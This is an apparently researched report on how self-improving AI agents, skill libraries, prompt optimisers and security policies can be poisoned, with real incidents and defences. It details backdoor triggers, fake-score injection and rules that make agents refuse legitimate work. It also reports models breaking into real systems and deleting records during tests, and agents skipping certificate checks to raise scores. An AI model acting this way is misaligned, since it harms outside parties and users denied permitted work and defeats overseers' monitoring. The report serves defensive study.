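$$P(\text{failure})\approx P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{applied})\times P(\text{wrong for this task}),$$

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Many experiments measure only one or two of these factors, so their success rates are often not comparable.

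### How a stranger's text becomes the agent's own procedure

Suppose Heron reads a documentation page that contains advice to switch off a security check. At first the advice comes from an unknown source, and a careful agent may ignore it. If Heron follows it, the action becomes part of Heron's own trajectory. If the task then succeeds, the reviewing model marks the trajectory as good, and the extracting model rewrites the action as a general recommendation. The next session loads that recommendation alongside the maker's own instructions. The advice has gained authority at each step, although nobody has checked whether it was sound.

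*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into three hurdles for an attacker. First, a poisoned record has to get past any filters. Second, the extracting model has to attribute the task's success to the attacker's behaviour, or a failure to its absence. Third, the behaviour has to survive when the model summarises and merges the records into a skill. The second hurdle is the most distinctive, because a model may treat an odd action as an accident. The attacker therefore writes records in which an obstacle appears, the harmful action removes it and the task succeeds.

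The team tested this on a spreadsheet skill, using harmless stand-ins for actions such as leaking passwords or deleting source files. Each batch had 30 records, three of them from the attacker. The harmful behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill, which analyses each trajectory separately before merging the lessons. A single poisoned record was much less effective. With three poisoned records in a batch of 100, the behaviour still entered the skill in 22 of 25 trials, so the number of poisoned records may matter more than their share of the batch, as it does for backdoors in pretraining.

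These figures cover only the first factor in the formula, because Chen and colleagues looked for the behaviour in the text of the new skill and never ran an agent with it. They also switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks.

### Backdoors planted through ordinary requests

Luo, Wang and Shu tested whether an attacker who can only submit tasks could plant a backdoor in a skill. They describe an agent that manages a company's invoices. After the attack, the agent edits invoices correctly but also replaces the payment account whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The user sees a finished task, and the company discovers the change only after paying.

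To plant such a rule, the attacker adds four worked examples to a request, showing that the extra action is right when the trigger is present and wrong when it is absent. The attacker also asks the agent to state the rule before applying it, so that the rule is written into the trajectory. The attacker repeats this across different tasks to make the rule look generally useful, and submits some ordinary tasks without the trigger.

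In the actual tests, the agent had to append a record to an answer or write a code into a spreadsheet cell, which are milder actions than changing a payment account. Luo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the original task correctly, so the attack's success rate cannot exceed the share of tasks solved. The table gives averages over three sets of tasks, for requests that contain the trigger.

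| Model | SkillOpt: tasks solved | SkillOpt: attack success | Trace2Skill: tasks solved | Trace2Skill: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.0% | 45.6% | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.6% | 66.7% | 70.6% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 70.6% | 58.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

With GPT-5.5, the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered task the agent solved. More capable models were often more vulnerable, partly because they solved more tasks.

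The attack needed few poisoned trajectories. Poisoning five of the 40 trajectories in a batch gave an average success rate of 39.4 per cent on SkillOpt, and poisoning 20 gave 51.7 per cent. Poisoning all 40 lowered the rate to 37.8 per cent, probably because the skill-writing model then had no examples of tasks without the action. Up to five later updates with clean data did not weaken the backdoor. With versions of OpenAI's open models trained to detect unsafe content, the attack success rate fell from 54 to 43 per cent on the smaller model but rose from 48 to 52 per cent on the larger one.

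On Trace2Skill, simply stating the rule in each request worked almost as well as the full attack's elaborate requests, succeeding 46.7 per cent of the time compared with 51.1 per cent. On SkillOpt the gap was much larger, at 20.6 against 45.6 per cent. A real attacker might have less success with either method, because a model that will append a harmless record may refuse to change somebody's bank details. The worked examples also look odd, so a company that screened trajectories before learning from them might notice.

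### A good lesson that loses its condition

A skill can do harm even if every trajectory it was learned from was a real success. Suppose Heron once correctly removed duplicate rows from a payroll file because an import had loaded the file twice. If the stored skill leaves out the double import and tells Heron to remove duplicate rows from every payroll file, Heron may later delete one of two genuine payments for the same amount.

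*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) turns this kind of mistake into an attack. The attacker cannot change the agent's trajectories or their results, but chooses successful ones in which a particular behaviour was appropriate and affected the result. In notes attached to these trajectories, the attacker credits the behaviour with the success and explains what would have gone wrong without it. The attacker picks examples from several kinds of task so that the behaviour looks like a general method.

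The researchers gave 15 such experiences to two skill-building systems, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent had answered a question correctly before the attack and then got it wrong in a way that matched the planted behaviour.

| Task | AutoSkill: accuracy before → after | AutoSkill: attack success | Trace2Skill: accuracy before → after | Trace2Skill: attack success |
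|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 94% → 24% | 73.7% | 92% → 13% | 71.1% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 80% → 58% | 17.9% | 79% → 4% | 95.7% |
| Write data-analysis code | 54% → 44% | 30.6% | 54% → 36% | 36.6% |

The headline success rate of 95.71 per cent is the highest of six results. An accuracy of 4 per cent on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, which would give about 50 per cent. The researchers excluded kinds of question unrelated to the planted behaviour, so the figures apply to tasks where the lesson can mislead rather than to an agent's ordinary workload.

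The attack also depends on the attacker's notes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the notes in a test on AutoSkill, accuracy on the first task recovered from 24 to 96 per cent. It recovered to the same level when they stopped arranging the examples across several kinds of task. Successful trajectories alone therefore did little damage in that test. A system that discarded outside commentary and drew lessons only from actions and results would remove much of the attacker's influence.

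Zhang and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' attack in a preliminary test, but it never produced the complete harmful behaviour in 18 attempts. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts made on it, although Chen and colleagues, using different behaviours and models, had succeeded in 369 of 600 trials on the same system. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the same attack succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time on one combination of task and system and less than 11 per cent on another. Success on one skill-building system therefore does not reliably predict success on another task.

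### Correct answers and imagined disasters

Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP) gets an agent to draw an overly cautious rule from unusual cases. The attacker submits cases that contain no false facts or malicious commands, and adds a severe but plausible consequence of handling them differently. In one case, an agent books a trip to Miami without checking the weather, and a hurricane strands the traveller. In another, a blizzard ruins a skiing holiday. The agent concludes that it must check the forecast before any booking, and later does so for an indoor business meeting in Chicago.

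A single unnecessary weather check does little harm, but the extra steps add up. With GPT-4o on the agent framework LangChain, the average number of steps per task rose from 1.2 to 2.8. A similar rule can be dangerous in medicine. After reading cases in which doctors overlooked a life-threatening condition, an agent learned to favour the diagnosis with the worst possible consequences. It then chose dengue fever as the diagnosis for a patient with chikungunya, because dengue is more likely to kill.

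The attack succeeded on GPT-4o 59 per cent of the time in mathematics, 52 per cent in medicine and 72 per cent in tool use. In mathematics, the agent stored the intended rule in 77 per cent of cases, so once the rule was stored, the remaining steps succeeded about three quarters of the time. On LangChain, accuracy in mathematics fell from 93 to 39 per cent. On OpenClaw, a GPT-5.4 agent's accuracy fell from 99 to 29 per cent in mathematics but only from 93 to 69 per cent in medicine.

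Most of the attack's effect came from the imagined consequences. In mathematics, the attack succeeded only 15 per cent of the time when GPT-4o saw the unusual problems and their solutions without any consequences. Summarising the cases into a rule also strengthened the attack. The agent failed 59 per cent of the time with the rule, compared with 47 per cent when it read the cases directly.

Wang and colleagues found that a model screening inputs and memories for harmful or false content reduced OEP's success rate only from 59 to 40 per cent. The same screening kept the success rates of four conventional attacks below 15 per cent. OEP's rate fell to 37 per cent when the agent looked for a wider range of examples before storing a rule, and to 29 per cent when several agents debated the rule.

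But the attack had little effect when adversarial cases made up a small share of the material the agent reviewed. It worked best when they made up all of it, which would be hard to arrange in a busy shared system. The disasters are also invented, so an agent that learned only from outcomes it could confirm would have no reason to store the rule.

### Extraction can remove the signs of an attack

A model that checks each new skill for poisoned lessons can miss them even if it would have caught the original trajectory. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 trajectories in which a harmful action had an innocent-sounding purpose, such as a "backup" that sent data outside the company. An LLM judge flagged 98.5 per cent of the trajectories, but only 11.4 per cent of the 264 skills that the skill-building system SkillX made from them.

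Part of this fall may come from how the researchers counted. Each trajectory produced about four skills, and some may have contained only harmless parts of the work. If one skill in four were harmful, a perfect judge would flag 25 per cent. A second system, Anything2Skill, gives a cleaner comparison because it produced roughly one skill for each trajectory it accepted. When Anything2Skill read the trajectories as documents, the judge's detection rate fell from 100 to 44 per cent.

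Names and descriptions explain some of the remaining difference. In a sample of SkillX skills, the judge flagged 37 per cent when it saw only their content, but 10 per cent when it also saw a reassuring name and description. The extracting model had written those names and descriptions based on the attacker's account of the work.

Deleting the poisoned trajectories did not delete the skills learned from them. When Ying and colleagues tested 25 tasks, poisoned skills led to a violation in 10 (40 per cent), and in 8 (32 per cent) after the researchers removed the source trajectories. They report this as 80 per cent persistence. They used only one model and judged most outcomes by whether the system selected a skill that looked harmful, not by running it. Even so, a company that discovers a poisoned record must also find every skill that came from it, which is impossible unless it has kept track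 of where each skill came from.

### A security rule that blocks honest work

Some security systems also learn from experience. Self-Evolving Defense (SED) reviews an agent's trajectories, and when its judge finds a harmful one, another model writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) use a genuine attack to make SED learn a rule that is too broad.

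In a test in a simulated Slack workspace, an agent read content containing a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and it obeyed. SED correctly identified the harm. But its new rule could classify adding people to channels as dangerous, when the problem was that the instruction came from an untrusted source.

After one such episode, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Before the attack it had completed all 50, even though SED had already learned from an unrelated injection. Afterwards it still completed every unrelated task and blocked the original attack in all 60 trials. An attacker could therefore make an assistant unreliable at one kind of work while it still passed all its security tests.

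The 50 requests were five tasks, each repeated ten times. The success rate was 36 per cent in the first batch and 52 per cent in the second, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all 20 poisoned runs refused at least one legitimate request. Ordinary use afterwards raised the success rate to around 60 to 65 per cent but did not remove the rule.

The attack can't start unless the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the instruction, so SED had nothing to learn from. Companies are most likely to rely on a system like SED when their agent is easy to fool, which is also when this attack works.

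Two changes reduced the damage. The first shows the rule-writing model a similar but legitimate request for contrast. The second generates several legitimate requests, checks whether the new rule would block them, and narrows the rule if so. With Nemotron, the first change raised the success rate from 52 to 82 per cent, and the second raised it to 88 per cent. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the first change worked better, raising the rate from 44 to 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the second. Some refusals persisted even when the rule was correctly worded, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

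Noor and Jiang also found that SED can learn a bad rule without an attacker. Its judge sometimes mistook legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague, for harmful ones, though Noor and Jiang did not measure how often. More direct attacks failed. SED's judge ignored all ten forged records of harmful actions, and flooding its memory did not push out a useful rule. In these tests, the weak point was generalizing from a correctly identified attack to a rule.

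### False feedback for prompt optimisers

An automatic prompt optimiser runs the current system prompt on a batch of requests, scores the answers, uses a language model to write a better prompt based on the scores, and then repeats the process. An attack on the optimiser can affect every later conversation because they all use the prompt it produces.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, compared attackers who control the requests with attackers who control the scores. They used GPT-4.1 both to answer requests and to rewrite the prompt, which started as a plain instruction to be helpful. They measured the largest rise, at any of 50 steps, in the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled. Taking the largest of 50 uncertain measurements tends to exaggerate the effect, but it does so for every kind of attack.

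| What the attacker controls | Score that guides the optimiser | Largest rise in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Helpfulness | −0.02 |
| Harmful requests | Two alternative scores | 0.16 and 0.18 |
| Requests with fake scores written into them | Helpfulness | 0.23 |
| The same, but with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless dataset | Helpfulness | 0.10 |
| Requests with fake scores written into them | Correctness | 0.48 |
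| The score itself | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.48 |

Harmful requests alone backfired under the default score, because the optimiser added safety rules to the prompt. The helpfulness score seems to reward some safety, and other scores gave less protection. Control of the real score was much more effective, raising the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 7 to 54 per cent, although the optimiser still had instructions to maximise helpfulness.

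An attacker may achieve a similar effect without access to the scoring system. In the fake-score attack, the attacker writes a high score into requests likely to produce a harmful answer and a low score into safer ones. The optimiser reads requests and scores together and treats the forged numbers as real feedback. The same confusion between data and instructions makes LLM judges vulnerable.

A simple defence is to mark clearly where each request begins and ends. It reduced the rise in attack success from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the average helpfulness score. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who imitates the markers. The defence also can't help if the attacker controls the real scores, which a company may buy from an outside service.

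### Thompson's compiler and agents that rewrite themselves

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a backdoor that cannot be found by reading a program's source code. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Thompson's corrupted compiler inserts a backdoor whenever it translates the login program. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it inserts the corruption into the new compiler. A programmer who recompiles the compiler from clean source code therefore still gets a corrupted one. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves.

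*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) examines whether a coding agent that modifies itself could pass on a flaw in a similar way. Such an agent attempts a benchmark, studies its results and changes its own tools or instructions. The new version then makes the next change. The attacker controls the benchmark but cannot alter the original agent or the model it runs on. Unlike BenchDoor's main experiments, this attack doesn't require training a model on poisoned data.

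The experiments covered three systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) writes new tools for itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites its own instructions, subject to review by a committee of three LLM judges. In Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, one agent rewrites another's instructions.

In each of the poisoned benchmark's five tasks, the agent has to write a program that fetches a web page over a secure connection. Such a program normally checks the site's certificate, which proves that the site is genuine. The test servers use certificates that no trusted authority has issued, so only an unsafe program that skips this check can pass. The agent isn't told this and has to work it out from error messages. A clean version of the benchmark has the same tasks but valid certificates.

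The original DGM resisted the attack. It was prompted to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in preliminary tests it never wrote the kind of code-producing tool the attack requires. The researchers then changed the prompt to encourage such tools. An attacker in their scenario could not have made this change, so the DGM results apply only to the modified system. SICA and Hyperagents needed no change to their prompts.

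### What the corrupted agents did on neutral tasks

Roesner and Kohno then gave each evolved agent ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to skip the certificate check. The table shows how many solutions skipped it in each run.

| Agent | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
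| DGM, modified prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| DGM, modified prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30 and 0/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| DGM, modified prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30 and 0/30 | Not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |

The outcome was almost all or nothing, and the formula for poisoned lessons helps explain why. The DGM wrote an unsafe tool in one run with gpt-oss-120b but never used it, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it wrote tools that were safe by default. But the same Claude model skipped the check every time in SICA and Hyperagents, which stored the lesson as a standing instruction. The model's general caution did not prevent this when the harness pushed it towards a higher score.

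The habit also spread to tasks that used a secure connection only incidentally, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. The corrupted agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of every 15 attempts. Hyperagents skipped it even in a task named "secure_fetch".

SICA's review committee did not stop the change. With Qwen, all three reviewers endorsed skipping the check everywhere because it improved the score. With Claude, the agent proposing the changes recognised that skipping the check was a security problem and suggested limiting it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction stayed in. The researchers then added a security reviewer. It approved the first unsafe change because the agent would otherwise fail the test, then required a safe version in the next round.

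Not every flaw spreads this way. Skipping the certificate check is common in programming, so the models can already do it. The resulting program also works normally on ordinary tasks, so nothing draws attention to the flaw. Benchmarks designed to teach agents to omit access checks or add a custom backdoor mostly failed. But Roesner and Kohno succeeded with two other common shortcuts, one of which ignores the signature that protects login data from forgery. On neutral tasks, the agents took that shortcut in 43 of 48 attempts with the modified DGM, 15 with SICA and 35 with Hyperagents.

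### Why clean benchmarks did not undo the damage

The researchers next let one corrupted version of each agent keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table again shows the number of neutral solutions that skipped the certificate check.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | DGM, modified prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the original benchmark | 28/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
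| General security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Benchmark designed to penalise this flaw | 8/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Thompson's compiler actively reinserts its backdoor, whereas these agents keep theirs because they have no reason to remove it. A program that skips the check passes the clean benchmark as easily as a safe one, so an agent with the bad instruction scores as well as one without it. The general security benchmark did test for the flaw, but its task didn't mention a secure connection and so didn't trigger the bad instruction. The agent therefore often wrote safe code there, which left little pressure to change the instruction.

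Only the benchmark designed for this flaw helped, and a defender could build it only after discovering what the attacker had planted. Even then, the DGM kept its unsafe tool and added a safe one. SICA kept the instruction but limited it to tasks that involve untrusted certificates. Only Hyperagents deleted it.

Every task in the experiment's benchmark required the same flaw. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few such tasks hidden in a large, reputable benchmark would have the same effect. Mixing poisoned tasks with legitimate ones would make the attack harder to notice but would also give the agent less reason to make the flaw a habit.

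The corrupted agents are easier to inspect than Thompson's compiler or a model with a backdoor in its weights, because the unsafe instruction or tool is in readable text, where an ordinary code scanner could find it. But reading the text is not enough if the reviewer cares mainly about the score, as SICA's committee did when it approved the change.

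## Which attacks and failures have occurred outside the laboratory?

Outside the laboratory, spammers have sent Google false feedback, criminals have stolen data from a supplier of AI training data, and businesses have tried to plant favourable memories of themselves in people's AI assistants. AI models have also broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, with no attacker involved. None of these is a confirmed case of hostile ratings or poisoned synthetic feedback changing a large language model in public use.

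### Early attacks on systems that learn from the public

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Within a day, a group of users got it to post offensive words and images. Microsoft's Peter Lee called this a coordinated attack and admitted that the company had overlooked this type of abuse. According to PCWorld, Lee didn't explain how the attack worked, but many people believed Tay learned the phrases that users had it repeat.

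Tay shows how quickly strangers will attack a public chatbot, but it is poor evidence that they changed what the chatbot had learned. Tay may only have repeated what people told it to say, in which case the attack did not affect later users. The attack would count as poisoning if Tay added the phrases to its vocabulary.

Gmail's spam filter is a better precedent because Google has explained how feedback enters it. *The War Against Spam*, an early Google paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes a reputation score for each source of email, such as a domain. The score depends on how much spam the source sends, as judged by an automatic classifier and by users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail immediately labels messages from sources with very low scores as spam, so spammers gain a lot by raising their score with false "Not Spam" clicks.

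Few honest clicks offset these clicks, because many users rarely check their spam folders. Missing reports can also mislead a filter. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, most of it could end up among the training examples of legitimate mail. An edit that a programmer keeps without checking is misleading in the same way, because the lack of an objection is mistaken for approval.

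Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to shift Google's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are evidence that attackers will organise false feedback on a large scale when they can profit from it, but Bursztein doesn't reveal whether any of them shifted the filter.

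A spam filter is also an easier target than a chatbot, because a click on "Not Spam" gives the filter the answer that the spammer wants it to learn. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer helps an attacker only if it changes what the model writes in response to other people's questions. But attackers could use the same methods against a chatbot. According to Bursztein, limits on what one account can do have created a black market in accounts and internet addresses. Capping each user's influence therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

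### From a security scanner to a supplier of training data

LiteLLM is a popular open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of it on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

Attackers got into LiteLLM's automated release system by compromising Trivy, a program the system ran to scan software for weaknesses. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three mistakes that made this so damaging. The release system didn't require a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could therefore read the passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean,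 so reading it would not have revealed the attack, as with Thompson's compiler.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a computer for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly.

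If a company sends answers to its LLM judge through a tampered library of this kind, the malicious code could also change the answers before the judge receives them, or change the judge's verdicts before the company does. LiteLLM reports only the theft of credentials.

One victim of the LiteLLM supply chain attack was Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Mercor confirmed the breach at the start of April and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not respond to Nolan's questions about this claim and did not immediately respond to Smalley's (*Mercor confirms security incident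 tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

In its *Notice of Data Breach*, dated 25 June 2026, Mercor told its experts that it had completed its investigation and that the incident had affected their personal information. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports a similar notice about clients and customers.

The breach also worried Mercor's customers, because the thieves may have obtained details of how AI companies select, label and train on data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A spokesman confirmed to Bindley (*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, 2026) that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic declined to comment.

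The commercial damage seems to have been limited. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach, but its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mercor was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October.

### Stolen data or altered data?

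The public accounts of the Mercor breach describe stolen or exposed data. Nolan, Smalley and The Next Web don't mention any altered training data, and neither do the claims they report from Lapsus$, so the breach is not a known case of poisoning.

It does show that criminals can reach a company several steps up the supply chain from a finished model. Some stolen credentials, such as a database password, may let a thief change records as well as copy them. To rule out tampering, a customer would have to compare the data it received with a copy the thieves could not have accessed. None of the three reports mentions such a check.

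Theft can also make later poisoning easier, because the most efficient attacks on preference labels require inside knowledge of the data and training method. If the reports about Mercor are right, the thieves may have obtained some of that knowledge, though they would still need a way to change the labels.

### Planted memories and poisoned web pages

Ordinary businesses have tried to change what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons with links that open the user's assistant with a prewritten request. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction as a memory, it may still favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

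Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts were meant to make the assistant store whole passages of advertising. A free software package lets website owners add such buttons with ready-made code.

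The figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. Its warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised" therefore goes further than the evidence. But the researchers counted only links in email, so they would have missed buttons that people found while browsing.

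This attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects only the person who clicks. It is also harder to recognise than an instruction hidden in a web page because the assistant receives the text as the user's own request, so an assistant that ignores commands in web pages may still obey it. Users can undo the damage by deleting the memory, if they think to look for it.

Poison Fountain is a campaign to corrupt AI models through the text that developers scrape from the web for training, not through ratings, judges or other feedback. The campaign shows that some people want to poison models, but not that any model has learned from their material. In the pretraining experiments, the few documents that planted a backdoor all taught the same response. A collection of unrelated errors would probably need to be much larger to have a noticeable effect.

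### Security tests that broke into real systems

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. No attacker had tampered with the tests. Anthropic has published the most detailed account, which covers four incidents.

All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before releasing a model, and one outside partner built all the ones that went wrong. The prompts stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking.

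| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, then used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |

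Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered three of these cases. The company then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

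Anthropic tested how evidence affected Mythos 5's behaviour by editing that evidence and restarting the model from various points in the record. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented some of the harm.

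The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This is probably right, but isolation would only have hidden the models' recklessness. The incidents also exposed a weakness in automated monitoring. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught these runs, it found that one type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The model produced this reasoning itself, whereas the reasoning in *Gaming the Judge* was doctored. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

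Other organisations had similar incidents. *Meta Model's Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company during a security test, and Google has confirmed that one of its models entered real companies' systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incidents at those three companies involved the same testing supplier. A mistake by one testing supplier can therefore affect several AI companies, much as the breach at Mercor did.

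Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

These incidents concern the tests companies run before release. They show that a test can harm people who are not involved in it, but they are not evidence that an outsider can corrupt a test score or a model's training.

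### Could hostile feedback have changed a model without anyone reporting it?

Feedback has accidentally changed released models, as with ChatGPT's flattery and Composer's needless questions. Attackers have also sent hostile feedback to a system in public use, but it was Gmail's spam filter, and Google did not publish the result.

A lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that no such attack on a language model has succeeded. Suppose someone starts with a belief $p$ that at least one attack has worked, and thinks that a successful attack would have become public with probability $d$. If no report appears, the belief should fall to

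$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 20 per cent and $d$ is 90 per cent, the belief falls to about 2 per cent. If $d$ is only 10 per cent, the belief falls only to about 18 per cent, so the silence is very weak evidence.

$d$ is probably high for an attack that affects every conversation, because users would complain. It is likely much lower for a false answer to a rare question or a backdoor that needs a trigger, because few people would ever see either one. Even if someone noticed a bad answer, the company would have to trace it to particular ratings or training records and rule out innocent causes, such as an error in the pretraining text. The company might then prefer not to publish its findings.

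In Anthropic's fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic missed this when it searched about 141,000 test records in July, and discovered it in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. That search could look for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A dishonest thumbs-up would be harder to find, because it looks the same in the logs as an honest one.

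## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Dishonest feedback is hard to spot, so a company does better to limit how much any one account, supplier or judge can change, and to make sure it can restore an earlier version of the system. No single defence protects the whole process from collecting feedback to releasing an update, and with each one the company loses some honest feedback, accuracy or time.

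### Limits on each account

Suppose an attack on Heron needs 100 poisoned ratings, and Heron's maker counts at most five ratings per account in each training cycle. The attacker then needs 20 accounts. More generally, an attacker who needs $M$ ratings and can spread them over $t$ cycles, with a cap of $c$ ratings per account per cycle, needs

$$\left\lceil\frac{M}{c\,t}\right\rceil\ \text{accounts.}$$

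When a company retrains every five hours, a single account can deliver all 100 ratings in 20 cycles, or just over four days. If the effect of the ratings builds up from one checkpoint to the next, the company also needs a cap over a longer period, such as a month.

A cap discards honest feedback too. If 900 users give two ratings each and 100 enthusiasts give 50 each, a cap of five keeps only 2,300 of the 6,800 ratings. The lost ratings come from the people who use Heron most, who are probably the most likely to try its less common functions. The maker can keep more of this information by counting each of an enthusiast's 50 ratings as a tenth of a rating. An attacker with one account still gets a total weight of five.

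False accounts weaken the cap. If they cost $1 each on the black market that serves spammers, an attacker could buy 20 for $20. Some attacks would cost much more. Hillel and colleagues' largest test with invented facts used 5,000 poisoned ratings, which would take 1,000 accounts to submit in a single cycle, at a cost of $1,000.

Identity checks, such as a phone number or payment card, raise the price of each account. They also put off people who value their privacy, but the maker can let anyone use Heron and train only on feedback from verified accounts.

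Rate limits are less useful here. GPT-5 returned the false answer 43 per cent of the time, so an attacker needs about 233 prompts to collect 100 upvotes. Spread over 20 accounts, that is about 12 prompts each, and programmers would not tolerate a limit low enough to prevent it. Rate limits are more useful for protecting a public ranking, where an attacker may have to submit tens of thousands of prompts.

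### Records of where data came from

A provenance record shows where a training example came from. For Heron, it would include the account or supplier, the time, the checkpoint that wrote the answer and the judge that labelled it. If a supplier later reports a breach, the maker can find the affected examples and every checkpoint trained on them. The record is useful even when nobody can recognise the poison by reading it, as with Phantom Transfer, an attack that survived filters given a full description of it.

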